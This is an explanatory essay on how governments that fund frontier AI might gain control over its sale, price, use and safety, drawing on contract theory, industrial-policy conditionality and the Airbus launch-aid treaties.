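# State funding of frontier AI and government control over its sale, price and use

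## What can a state ask for when it pays for frontier AI?

State funding of frontier AI means public spending on the development or purchase of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some governments give developers grants, some rent them computers cheaply, some buy shares in them, and some are customers. Besides getting the technology, these governments may want a say in what checks a model passes before it is sold, who can buy it, how much it costs and what people use it for. Paying does not automatically give them that say, which depends largely on how they pay and how badly the developer needs the money.

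### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Newer models soon overtake it, so a state that helps pay for one frontier model will usually have to bargain again if it wants a say over the successor.

A developer trains a model by running a very large amount of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The final weights make up the model, so anyone who holds them can run and alter it without asking the developer. Training and running a model both take compute, or processing power. Most compute comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that data centres house by the thousand.

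Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. With hosted access, the model stays on the servers of its developer or another provider, and customers send it requests over the internet. The provider can charge for each request, monitor what customers do and cut off their access. A state that wants control over a model can therefore get much more of it under hosted access. Once the weights are on other people's machines, the developer has little control to share with its funder, apart from licence terms it can enforce in court.

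### Five ways to pay and four things to control

The simplest payment is a grant, which the developer does not pay back. The state can pay it all at once or in tranches, which are instalments it releases only when the developer has met agreed terms.

A state that subsidises compute gives the developer machine time below the market price instead of cash. India does this on a large scale. By December 2025 its government was offering GPUs at ₹65 (about 70 US cents) an hour, according to the Financial Express.

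A repayable advance also pays for development, but the state gets its money back through a levy on each unit sold. European governments have financed airliners this way, usually under the name repayable launch aid. The state shares the commercial risk because it recovers little if the product sells badly. Unlike aircraft, AI models mostly aren't sold in countable units, so the levy would have to fall on something else, such as revenue.

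A state can also become a part-owner by buying shares or receiving them in exchange for other support. The shares may carry votes, a veto over certain decisions, or neither. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, as Kalash (2026) notes in the opinion article *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*

Finally, the state can sign a purchase contract and pay to use a model, as any customer would. It is often larger than most customers and may want things that others don't, such as a version that runs on its own secure network.

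In return for funding, a state might want control over who can buy a model, to keep it from foreign rivals or to ensure that domestic firms and public bodies can get it. It might also want control over price, which could mean a discount for hospitals and universities or a cap for everyone. It could seek to prohibit some uses, such as mass surveillance, or to gain permission for uses that the developer's own rules forbid. Finally, it could set safety conditions, such as testing before release, accident reporting, or security good enough to prevent theft of the weights.

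In the table, "clause" means that the payment carries the control only if the two sides write it in as an extra term.

| Payment | Who may buy | Price | Uses | Safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Clause | Clause | Clause | Clause, with later tranches as the sanction |
| Subsidised compute | Clause | Clause | Direct, for work on the state's machines | Direct, if the next allocation waits for a test |
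| Repayable advance | Clause | Indirect, since the levy adds to the cost of each sale | Clause | Clause |
| Shares | Votes or veto | Votes or veto | Votes or veto | Votes or veto |
| Purchase contract | Clause, such as exclusivity | Direct, for what the state buys | Direct, for the state's own use | Direct, for the version delivered |

Shares look like the broadest instrument, but a small holding without votes carries none of the four controls. A purchase contract is narrower, because its terms mostly cover only the state's own copy or account, but it is probably firmer, because the buyer can refuse delivery. The control that a grant gives depends almost entirely on how it is drafted. Duties that a firm accepts in return for public support, beyond the subsidised activity itself, are called conditionality, and a grant without them leaves the developer free of all four controls.

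States can also ask for more practical terms than the four headings suggest. Kalash proposes that states which provide money, compute or infrastructure should negotiate for warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), a share of revenue, rights of access, and a duty to keep critical public services running if the developer gets into trouble. He also proposes escrow, where a third party holds safety documents or essential parts of the system in case the developer fails. Access and continuity are probably easier to get than a general power over price or use, since they are a fairly small burden on a healthy company.

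### Leverage from money and power from law

Leverage here means the ability to make a developer do something it would not otherwise do, by granting, withholding or taking back something it values, such as money or permission. States can give or refuse many permissions without spending anything.

Discussions of the subject often mix what states pay for with what they permit or forbid. Kalash argues that the nationalisation of AI has already begun, and his list of its parts includes shares, subsidies, compute and purchases on which firms come to depend, but also exports and deals that states can veto on security grounds. The list is a reasonable picture of states moving closer to AI companies, but it is less useful for working out what public money buys, because export controls and security vetoes work just as well on a company that has never taken public money. The European Union's new Product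 Liability Directive also applies to companies without public funding. As Kalash points out, it treats software, including AI systems, as a product that can cause harm and makes its producer liable without proof of fault.

A fairly reliable way to tell whether a state's power comes from law is to ask whether the state would still have it if it had never paid the developer. For example, Kalash lists the American experiment with revenue-sharing on exports of strategic chips beside the US government's stake in Intel. Under revenue-sharing, however, the company pays the state, and the state can ask for a share only because exporters need its licence.

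The test is hard to apply in some cases. Leverage from funding also depends on law, because courts enforce funding contracts. And a few legal rights exist only where public money was spent. A march-in right, for example, lets a government license a publicly funded invention to others against the owner's wishes, in circumstances set by statute.

In practice, funding conditions and laws differ most in how a developer can avoid them. It can avoid a funding condition by turning down the money, but to avoid a law it has to leave the jurisdiction or persuade the legislature to change it. Complying with a law also puts a developer at less of a disadvantage, because its competitors face the same rule. Funding terms are attractive because a ministry can write them in weeks, fit them to one company and demand things that no general statute would contain.

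Kalash wants content, safety and liability rules to come from general legislation, enforced by independent regulators and courts, rather than from governments' pressure as shareholders. He argues that a government that owns part of a company has a conflict of interest and may treat it leniently in investigations, liability or a break-up, so a payment meant to bring control could weaken the control the state already had. He gives no case of this happening to an AI developer. To reduce the conflict, he suggests that a separate fund hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, but this would give up most of the uses of shares listed in the table above. He still lists model-safety testing among the possible returns for public support, so he evidently sees some room for safety terms in a funding bargain.

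### How large the public sums are

How much a state can ask for depends partly on what other funding the developer could get. The IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's main AI programme, is a convenient yardstick because its budget is public and itemised. The cabinet approved ₹10,371.92 crore (about ₹104 billion) in March 2024, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, and the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, says the money covers five years. At the closing rate of 92.50 rupees to the dollar on 1 December 2026, reported in Mint's *Rupee gives up 8-month high*, the budget is about $1.12 billion.

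OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that it had closed a funding round with $122 billion in "committed capital", at a valuation of $852 billion. The committed capital is roughly 109 times India's five-year budget. OpenAI also reported revenue of $2 billion a month, so India's whole budget equals a little over two weeks of OpenAI's sales at that time.

Some of the committed capital is conditional, however. Amazon promised $50 billion of the total, but $35 billion of this depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Frontier developers therefore accept conditions from private investors too. For a state, developers' dislike of conditions is a smaller obstacle than having far less money to offer. Amazon's conditional portion alone is about 31 times the Indian budget.

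OpenAI's next round went less smoothly. It had hoped for up to $30 billion. By 6 November 2026 it had received about $11 billion in the first close (the first completed part) of a round at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* says the round could reach $20 billion in total. Six days later CNBC reported that OpenAI had raised $15 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. It is unclear whether more money had come in or the outlets were counting differently. Even $11 billion is about ten times what India plans to spend over five years.

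OpenAI is not a special case. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion with a private placement of shares, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares at $83 each, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Their part of the proceeds was about $1.9 billion, more than the IndiaAI budget.

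If anything, the comparison makes public spending look larger than it is, because the Indian money covers training courses, datasets and start-up finance as well as models. In the Financial Express's breakdown, compute gets ₹4,563 crore (about $493 million), foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build, get ₹1,971 crore (about $213 million), and "Safe & Trusted AI" gets ₹20.46 crore (about $2.2 million). Prothom Alo reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026. India has also spent much less than it planned. Actual spending in the financial year 2024–25 was ₹19.25 crore, the government cut the next year's budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and it allocated ₹1,000 crore for the year after. Together, these three years come to less than a fifth of the five-year total.

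### Who can refuse

Suppose a state offers a developer $200 million on condition that it never sells a model abroad. If the developer expects to earn $1 billion from foreign customers, it will refuse. If the condition would cost it only $50 million, it may accept, unless another investor offers the same $200 million without the condition. A developer with many willing investors will accept only minor conditions from any one of them, but if it has no other source of money, it might accept conditions that cost it nearly as much as the state's money is worth to it.

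On the figures above, OpenAI and Anthropic are close to the first position. A developer inside a large company may not need outside investors. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, expects capital expenditure of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, according to the Financial Express. As a funder, at least, a programme of India's size would have almost no leverage over these companies.

The Indian government has more leverage over the country's start-ups than over frontier developers. Indian start-ups together raised $1.3 billion last year, according to an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group cited in the Financial Express, so the IndiaAI budget of around $224 million a year is a large sum to them. The government can probably ask quite a lot of a small Indian laboratory, and the terms it does set belong with those of other public AI programmes. But these laboratories are not at the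 frontier, so this leverage gives the government little control over frontier AI. The three models that came out of the programme in late 2026 have between 2 billion and 26 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and the government presents them as suited to specialised work and to secure, offline settings. India still relies heavily on foreign companies for advanced AI.

What a state can ask for also depends on whether the developer wants what the state offers. Rhodium found that nearly 80% of India's subsidised GPUs sit unused. Few Indian start-ups train their own models, and most build applications on established cloud platforms, so threatening to withdraw cheap training capacity would give the state little leverage over them.

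Some state money does reach frontier AI companies through investment funds. OpenAI says that MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, co-led its March funding round and that Temasek, which is owned by Singapore's government, also took part. MGX invested again in November. But these funds are among more than two dozen named investors, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the size of their holdings or any rights attached to them.

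States could gain bargaining power over developers if private investors became scarce. OpenAI cut its November target during a sell-off in AI shares, and according to CNBC it keeps raising money because it is burning through a lot of cash despite strong revenue growth. But Anthropic listed two weeks later at a price above its target range, which suggests that private investors were not yet scarce.

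## When does paying for a technology give a state control over it?

Even if a developer takes a state's money and accepts its conditions, the state's control can weaken after they sign the contract, either because something happens that the contract doesn't cover or because the developer already has most of the money. Economists developed the theory of both problems with printers, prisons and mines in mind, and most of it applies to AI.

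### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that no contract can cover everything. They divide the rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual control rights, which cover all the rest. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights. In their example, a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies and then finds that there is demand for a second run. If the contract has no clause on further runs, the owner of the press decides whether to print one. The publisher can still get the extra copies, but it has to pay the owner to agree.

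Their formal model has two dates. At date 0 two firms sign a contract, and each manager then invests effort in the relationship. At date 1 the owner of each asset has the right to make the production decisions about it that were too complicated to specify at date 0. By then the circumstances are clear and the two sides can renegotiate at no cost, so they reach an efficient decision whoever owns the assets. Ownership affects how they split the gain, because an owner can refuse to cooperate and so gets more. Each manager foresees the split, which affects how much effort they invest at date 0.

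Suppose a state pays for a training run and gets a clause that caps the price of the resulting model for hospitals. A year later, the developer uses that model's outputs to train a smaller, cheaper one. The contract doesn't mention the smaller model, so the developer decides who can have it and what they pay. The state can ask for the same cap, but it will have to offer something new in exchange.

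Buying the developer would solve this problem, but managers who lose their residual rights have less reason to invest effort, since the new owner can take part of the benefit. The new owner can't reassure them by promising to intervene only when it is useful, because residual rights cover decisions that nobody could describe in advance. A government that took over a laboratory to control its releases could also redirect its research, and researchers who expected this might well leave. In the model, one firm should buy the other only if control raises the productivity of its own management by more than it lowers that of the other firm's management.

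Control over decisions is also different from access to information. Grossman and Hart assume that a contract can allow any audit of an independent company that an owner could carry out in a subsidiary. A state can therefore get inspection rights without owning any of the company, as long as it has them written into the contract before signing.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership of an asset as only the right to exclude other people from it. In its example of a yacht, a chef can learn, at a cost of 100, a cuisine that is worth 240 to one tycoon and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to share the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon, so he gets 80 and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef doesn't need this particular skipper and shares the 240 only with the tycoon, so he gets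 120 and learns it. The chef is more likely to do what benefits the tycoon when the tycoon controls access to the yacht.

A state that owns a data centre has power over a developer that trains there, because it can shut the developer out. That power lasts only as long as the developer needs those machines. Once training is over, the developer can run the weights on anyone's suitable hardware and can refuse the state access to them.

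Hart and Moore point out that an owner can dismiss one person and keep the rest of the firm, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A ministry that objects to one executive's decision to release a model is in the customer's position. They also note that a firm can get a share of another's profits by contract and needs ownership only for control. A state that negotiates a share of revenue, as Kalash recommends, therefore gets income but no say in how the developer runs its business.

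### Can a contract secure safety?

Even a careful contract may leave out what the state cares about most. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a government that can either provide a service itself or pay a private contractor to do it. The service's manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs or effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c(e)* but reduces quality by *b(e)*, and improving quality is worth *β(i)* after production costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. The contract is too vague to rule out either kind of change.

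Society does best when the last unit of each effort brings in exactly what it costs, with the damage to quality included:

*c′(e) − b′(e) = 1* and *β′(i) = 1*

A private contractor that owns the facility chooses differently:

*c′(e) = 1* and *½β′(i) = 1*

The contractor ignores the damage *b* because it keeps the savings while the government bears the loss of quality. It therefore cuts costs too far. It also puts too little into improvements, because it has to negotiate a price for each one and gets only half the gain. A public employee needs permission both to cut costs and to make improvements, so the employee and the government take the damage into account when they bargain. But the employee gets at most half of any gain, and less if the government can easily replace them, so they do too little of both.

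In the model, private provision is always cheaper than public provision, but its quality can be higher or lower. The government should provide the service itself when the harm from cost-cutting is almost as large as the savings, and either innovation in quality matters little or public employees are about as good at it as private ones.

Hart and colleagues' main case is prisons. The American Correctional Association publishes 463 standards that a prison contract can adopt. Some are precise, such as those on the number of meals and calories, but those on the use of force mostly require a written policy that restricts it to situations such as justifiable self-defence. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 in two state prisons. The state's evaluators gave this difference little weight because the prisons may have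 reported injuries differently, and a comparison of three prisons can't settle much. Hart and colleagues are more confident about weapons, where they favour private suppliers because a government can test a weapon against a detailed specification and because innovation is very important.

Some parts of AI safety are easier to write into a contract than others. A contract can require a developer to run a named test, let outside evaluators in before a release, or report an accident within a set number of hours, and a court can check whether the developer did so. It is much harder to specify how thoroughly the developer should search for dangerous behaviour that nobody has described yet, or what it should do when test results are ambiguous. A developer in a hurry can save time on both without breaking the contract. Officials may notice, but in the model, both sides can see the quality and still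 can't prove it to a court.

The model may also understate the problem, because it assumes that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves. Skipping a week of checks could do far more damage than it saves if the developer then releases a dangerous AI model. Hart and colleagues expect competition to help where customers can judge quality for themselves. In AI, it would probably make models more reliable but do less for people harmed by someone else's use of them. However, innovation matters at least as much in AI as in weapons, which counts against moving development into government. The theory seems to favour private development, with the state keeping a residual right over a few decisions, above all the decision to release.

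Contracts also need someone to enforce them. ESMOR won a contract for an immigration detention centre in New Jersey with a low bid that assumed low wages. It hired former warehouse guards, which the contract allowed, but gave them less training than the contract required. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. According to Hart and colleagues, the immigration service had not done what it could to enforce the contract.

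### Why a threat to stop paying is hard to believe

The obvious sanction for a breach is to stop paying. The economist János Kornai observed in 1979 and 1980 that firms in the socialist economies of Eastern Europe took little notice of profit because they knew the state would cover their losses. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. Most explanations of it are political, such as the fear of unemployment, but Dewatripont and Maskin's *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) shows that it can arise even if the funder cares only about money.

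In their model, a bank lends one unit of capital to a project without knowing whether it is good or poor. A good project pays off after one period. A poor one returns nothing unless the bank lends a second unit. Suppose the project would then return 1.3. The bank would never have lent 2 to get back 1.3, but by now the first unit is gone. It would lose 1 by stopping and only 0.7 by continuing, so it continues. People with poor projects can predict this, so they apply for loans they would not have sought if they had expected the bank to stop.

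Splitting the money between two banks can restore discipline. The second unit then has to come from a bank that can't observe how well the first has supervised the project. Because the first bank must share the proceeds, it supervises less, and the return on the second unit falls, say to 0.9. Nobody will lend 1 to get back 0.9, so the project will stop. Knowing this, people with poor projects don't seek funding. Dewatripont and Maskin add that small, separate lenders also deter good projects that take a long time to pay off.

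Their analysis concerns failing projects, but the reasoning also applies to broken conditions. If the developer of a national flagship model skips an agreed safety review, the state can withhold the last instalment only by giving up a model it has mostly paid for. The ministers who announced the model would then have to explain why. The developer knows this and will take the threat less seriously. A state could make the threat more believable by letting a separate agency decide on later instalments, or by requiring a private co-investor to contribute at each stage, though research that takes longer to produce results might then suffer.

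According to Maskin (1996), Western economies are less prone to soft budgets than socialist economies were, but they are not immune. Public ownership may soften budgets further. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* revises the prison model by assuming that government managers lack control rights and so face softer budgets, which weakens their incentives.

South Korea in the 1970s is the usual example of a state that carried out its threats. It subsidised heavy industry, monitored each firm's exports and withdrew support from those that performed badly, according to Reid's article for a Harvard project on industrial policy. But the same government rescued firms in financial trouble, and Venugopalan, writing for the same project, describes repeated bailouts of the conglomerates that grew out of the policy. Korea's threats were probably most believable while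 no single firm was too important to lose.

### How leverage shrinks as the state delivers

In the early 1970s the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts from foreign companies to the governments that host them. A mining company can demand generous terms before it digs, because the government wants the investment. Once the mine is built, the company can't take it away, and the government can raise taxes or rewrite the concession. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. A state that funds AI is in the mining company's position, because it can't take back the computing time it has provided, and the developer has the weights.

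In an example with invented figures, a state offers a developer compute that the developer values at $1.2 billion, in return for repayments of $0.4 billion. The developer gains $0.8 billion, so it will accept conditions that cost it up to that amount. It owes repayments only on the compute it receives, the contract has no clawback (a clause that lets the state recover what it has already paid), and nobody expects another round of funding. If the state withholds the rest after three-quarters of the compute has arrived, the developer loses compute worth $0.3 billion but saves $0.1 billion in repayments, a net loss of $0.2 billion. The developer will therefore drop any condition that would cost it more than $0.2 billion to keep, even though it accepted the condition when it signed.

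In general, let *V* be the value of the support to the developer, *R* the repayments, *N = V − R* the net benefit, and *s* the share already delivered. The state's leverage, *L*, is the largest cost that the developer will bear to avoid the sanction:

*L = (1 − s)N*

*V* depends on the alternatives. If the developer could rent the same machines elsewhere for $0.9 billion, *V* is $0.9 billion and the state starts with leverage of only $0.5 billion. Adding clawback, future funding and doubt about the state's resolve gives a fuller version:

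*L = t(1 − s)N + psN + qF*

Here *t* is the chance that the state would withhold the rest, and *p* is the chance that it would recover the net benefit already delivered. *F* is what the next round of funding would be worth to the developer, and *q* is how much a breach would reduce the developer's chance of getting it. The table continues the example with *t* = 1, *p* = 0.5, *F* = $0.5 billion and *q* = 0.4.

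| Share delivered | Withholding alone | With clawback | With clawback and a possible next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Three-quarters | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| All | $0 | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion |

Tranches help because they let the state choose how much it has delivered when a condition falls due. Suppose a safety test before release would cost the developer $0.3 billion, mainly through delay. The state can enforce the test by withholding alone if it has kept back half of the compute, but not if it has kept back only a quarter. However, keeping back compute may slow training and so make the support less valuable. Tranches also don't help enforce a duty that outlasts the final payment, such as a ten-year cap on prices. If the developer thinks there is only an even chance that the state will carry out its threat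 to withhold compute, the $0.2 billion in the table becomes $0.1 billion.

With clawback, the state has more to recover as it delivers more of the subsidy. If recovery were certain and complete, leverage would stay at $0.8 billion throughout. In practice, the state has to prove a breach, the developer needs to have the money, and ministers have to be willing to demand it from a company they have promoted. A start-up that has spent its subsidy on training can't return it. A large company can, but it may refuse to sign if it fears having to repay a large sum over an accidental breach.

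A developer that has received all of its state funding may keep cooperating if it hopes for another round. This incentive is strongest for developers that still need the state's money. A successful developer can raise money from private investors instead, so the state's leverage weakens just as the model becomes important. A levy on sales, like those on European airliners, doesn't add to this leverage, because the developer owes it whether or not it keeps the other conditions.

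Every term in the formula also depends on a written condition. If the contract doesn't cover a decision, there is no breach to punish, and the state is back in the position of the publisher who wants a second print run.

### What governments ask for in return

*Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) gives the most systematic account of the conditions that governments attach to support for firms. For example, if a government subsidises a firm's exports and requires the firm to train its workers, the training requirement counts as a condition but the resulting increase in exports does not.

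Their taxonomy sorts conditions along four dimensions. The first is the behaviour the government wants from the firm: fair and affordable access to the product, work towards a public goal such as lower emissions (direction), profit-sharing through royalties or shares, or reinvestment of profits in research or training. For AI, access conditions would cover who can buy a model and at what price, and direction conditions would cover uses and safety. Profit-sharing and reinvestment mostly determine where the money goes, so a government could secure both and still have no influence on how anyone uses the model.

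The other three dimensions concern the deal itself. Conditions may be fixed in advance or open to negotiation as the work goes on. The two sides may share losses, gains or both. The government may or may not set measurable targets and check whether they are met.

Several of the ten programmes are easy to understand in terms of leverage. The German state bank KfW lent money for energy-efficient buildings and wrote off part of the loan, up to 40% for the best renovations, only after experts had certified the result, so the borrower had a good deal to lose until the work was finished. ScotWind, which leases seabed off Scotland to wind-farm developers, asks them to state how much they will invest in their supply chains. Developers who spend less than a quarter of what they promised don't get the final lease. That threshold looks lenient, and developers can also revise their statements. Israel's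 research grants require firms to pay royalties once they make a profit, to manufacture in Israel and not to pass the know-how to third parties. Few of the programmes share gains so explicitly.

Under the US CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, subsidised firms can't buy back shares or pay dividends for five years. Pamilih notes that the act also limits their expansion of chip-making in countries of concern. A state might want a similar limit on an AI developer. But a developer can move its technology abroad far more easily than a chipmaker can move a factory, because it can copy a model's weights to another country in minutes.

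Mazzucato and Rodrik describe the variety of conditions and leave their causal effects to future research. They distinguish whether a condition made a firm do something it would not have done otherwise from the harder question of whether the result was worth the cost. For example, an outside evaluation of the KfW programme they describe found that the government got back about four euros for every euro it spent. That figure covers cheap loans, debt relief and standards together, so it can't be used to work out what the standards alone added.

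According to Venugopalan, the peer-reviewed version appeared in *Industrial and Corporate Change* in 2026 and keeps the four dimensions. He concludes from the cases that conditions work when they are clear, can be monitored, and a government enforces them. This is plausible and agrees with the theory above, but a handful of chosen cases without comparison groups can't establish it.

### When conditions drive firms away

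Conditions can also be too demanding. Luuk Schmitz of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies gives the example of the European Union's Important Projects of Common European Interest, a scheme that lets member states subsidise strategic industries such as batteries and microchips and has allocated more than €37 billion since 2018. His *Industrial Policy Conditionality* reports that approval routinely takes four to five years and that fourteen of the 27 member states have never taken part. He thinks the procedure favours firms and governments that are good at paperwork over those with the most to contribute.

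Some conditions defeat their own purpose. Projects often have to show innovation beyond the global state of the art. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would have strategic reasons not to build a more advanced factory in Europe than it has at home, so the rule can exclude one of the firms best able to help. Other firms keep their projects just below the €50 million threshold for clawback, accepting a smaller subsidy to keep *p* in the example at zero.

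For frontier AI, the delay alone would probably keep the state from gaining much control. Compute that arrives four years late is worth little to a developer whose competitors have released several new models in the meantime, so the developer would have little reason to accept the state's conditions in return.

Mazzucato and Rodrik accept that a long list of conditions can stifle innovation. They recommend that the state set a firm goal and let companies choose how to meet it, as the Apollo programme did with the Moon landing. In an essay published by the IMF (2024), Mazzucato gives the example of developers who must meet a strict net-zero standard for buildings but can choose how, such as by using timber or low-carbon concrete.

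This is a good answer where someone can measure the goal. An inspector can certify how much energy a building uses, but nobody can yet certify in the same way that a general-purpose model is safe. A developer that is free to choose its method may choose the cheapest one that passes the agreed tests, which is the cost-cutting problem from the prison model. For the parts of safety that are hard to measure, a state may have to specify some of the method, such as who tests the model and how long they get, and accept that this will put some developers off.

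Schmitz advises matching funding conditions to how uncertain the technology is. Where nobody knows how a technology will develop, he prefers milestones, repayable advances and evaluation afterwards to detailed tests at the start. This would shorten the wait for money and let officials revise their demands as they learn, but the state would need something left to withhold when the evaluation is complete.

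A government can also keep firms interested by letting them choose between conditions. Morocco gives incentives to investors who put in about $5.5 million and create 50 permanent jobs, or who invest less and create 150. A government could similarly let an AI developer choose between a price cap for public bodies and a larger share of revenue for the state. It should probably not make safety testing one of the options, because the developers with most to hide would choose something else. Reid, who favours letting firms choose, acknowledges that there is little evidence so far on how well this works.

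## What control did governments keep over the airliners they financed?

European governments have spent heavily on airliners since the 1960s, mostly hoping to catch up with American manufacturers. Much of the money went to Airbus, a consortium that French and German companies set up in December 1970 and that Spanish and British companies later joined. The governments lent money for each new model and expected to recover it from sales. This makes Airbus a useful precedent for states that want to fund AI, and some people have proposed a similar consortium for AI. Several of the governments' agreements are treaties, so what the governments obtained besides repayment is fairly easy to check.

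### What five governments asked for

In July 1995 France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain and Belgium signed the *Arrangements concerning the Airbus A 330 / A 340 Programme*, which covers two related long-range airliners. Each government would lend its own manufacturer up to a fixed amount for development. The limit was 7.8 billion francs in France and £450 million in the UK. Airbus would reimburse the manufacturers from the proceeds of aircraft sales, and the manufacturers would repay their governments.

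The governments required a lot of information from Airbus. It had to agree technical milestones with the Airbus Executive Agency, which acted for all five governments. It also had to keep the agency informed about costs, report any change in the development work immediately, and submit its contracts with the manufacturers for the agency's approval. The Intergovernmental Committee, made up of government representatives, decided each country's share of the development costs. If costs rose above the agreed amounts, the companies had to pay the difference.

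The governments were just as careful about where the work went. As far as possible, each country's industry was to get the same share of production as it had of development. Airbus had to send the agency a list of the suppliers it planned to invite to bid for equipment, and then explain each choice.

Airbus also had to obtain the safety certificates for both aircraft. This clause mainly protected the lenders, who would have got nothing back from an aircraft that nobody could use. It added nothing to aviation regulators' power, because airlines couldn't have flown passengers in an uncertified aircraft even if no government had lent anything.

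Another clause barred each government from helping its manufacturers develop or build a civil aircraft that competed with the A330 or A340, unless all the governments agreed otherwise. This protected their investment but weakened their bargaining position, because no government could threaten to back a rival.

The agreement contains no clause on the price of the aircraft, who could buy it or how they could use it. Even the choice of versions stayed largely with the companies. One annex provides for a "combi" version if there was enough demand, and another records that Airbus and the manufacturers stopped work on it because there wasn't. The governments foresaw later versions, the equivalent of Grossman and Hart's second print run, but promised only to consult one another about extending the agreement to cover them.

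### What the governments could veto

The governments may still have had a say despite the lack of a price clause, because the agreement carries over the Intergovernmental Committee's powers and voting rights from an earlier one on the A320, a smaller airliner. The A320 agreement is an annex to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp houdende goedkeuring van de Overeenkomst betreffende het Airbus A 320 programma* (1993), a bill to ratify it. France, Germany and the UK could each block any decision by the committee. Spain and Belgium each had a veto on four matters, including changes to the agreement and to their own participation. Belgium could use its veto only where its own interests were at stake, but this was still generous for a country paying 1.42% of the development cost.

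However, a veto covers only the decisions that reach the committee. The committee dates from a 1969 Franco-German agreement, which the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, reprints in *Overeenkomst inzake de verwezenlijking van de Airbus A-300 B* (1971). The agreement's first article puts the committee in charge of the governments' part in the programme. The committee's job was to report on technical, industrial, commercial and financial progress, supervise the agreement, and discuss problems with the manufacturers. It could therefore ask difficult questions about sales, and a company that wanted a loan for its next model would probably have listened. But neither the first article nor the A320 agreement gives the committee the power to set a price or choose a customer.

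The governments came closest to commercial control in the A320 agreement's rules on outside partners. Manufacturers needed the governments' consent to subcontract airframe work to companies in other countries, which they might want to do to help Airbus sell aircraft there. In principle, a government could have blocked a subcontract that would have helped a sale.

The largest lenders could also end a programme. A 1982 agreement on two earlier airliners, the A300 and A310, required Germany, France and the UK to consult Belgium and the Netherlands before stopping either one, but the two smaller countries could not block the decision (Tractatenblad, *Overeenkomst betreffende het Airbus-programma*, 1982). The power to stop a programme was a strong threat, but a government that used it because it disliked a price would lose the aircraft, the jobs and its future repayments.

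The governments also accepted duties that made their votes harder to use as leverage. The 1970 agreement that brought in the Netherlands required their representatives to avoid hampering the programme's progress, and the 1982 agreement required them to try to promote its success when they took decisions. A representative who withheld consent to a technical change until Airbus dropped a particular customer would have found that hard to reconcile with either duty.

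The treaties also came late. Belgium approved its part in the A320 in July 1984, signed the agreement in 1991 and asked its parliament to ratify it in January 1993, when series production was already under way. Governments had been negotiating with one another and with the manufacturers for years by then, so they had not lent the money blindly. But a government that wanted to add a new condition to the treaty would have had little money left to withhold.

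The national loan contracts may have given governments rights that the treaties don't mention. When the European Union gave the United States a list of its past support in 1992, it left out key terms and conditions, according to GAO's *Long-Term Viability of U.S.-European Union Aircraft Agreement Uncertain* (1994), a report by the US Congress's auditors. A hidden price cap would be surprising, though, because the governments were relying on sales proceeds to get their money back.

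### How launch aid works

Airbus' *EU US Agreement on Large Civil Aircraft 1992* (2021) describes launch aid as "repayable royalty-based loans". The manufacturer repays them through a levy on each aircraft delivered, so the state has much the same interest as the manufacturer in selling as many aircraft as possible. A government that blocked sales to certain buyers would reduce the repayments it received.

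Government support covered about 75% of the development cost of earlier Airbus programmes, according to a 1990 study by Gellman Research Associates for the US Department of Commerce, cited by GAO. The study estimated the net support committed at $13.1 billion, or $25.8 billion including the opportunity cost of the money. Airbus called the larger figure "a gross exaggeration". The US International Trade Commission thought the study's launch aid figures appeared accurate apart from slight adjustments, but it found the opportunity cost harder to judge.

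Gellman also concluded that Airbus would not have been commercially viable without this support. If so, the governments had enormous leverage before they committed money to each programme. They seem to have used that leverage to secure repayment, information and work for factories in their own countries.

The United States objected to the subsidies, and in July 1992 it signed an agreement with the European Economic Community to limit them. Enforcement and Compliance, a unit of the Commerce Department, publishes the text as *European Union Agreement On Trade In Large Civil Aircraft*. Governments could cover at most 33% of the development cost of a new airliner. They had to charge interest of at least their own borrowing rate on the first 25 percentage points, and at least one percentage point more on the other eight. The levies had to be high enough to repay the support within 17 years if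 the aircraft sold as forecast. Before lending, a government needed a cautious appraisal showing that the programme could reasonably be expected to recover all its costs. The agreement banned new support for production and, apart from minor changes, any easing of the terms of earlier loans.

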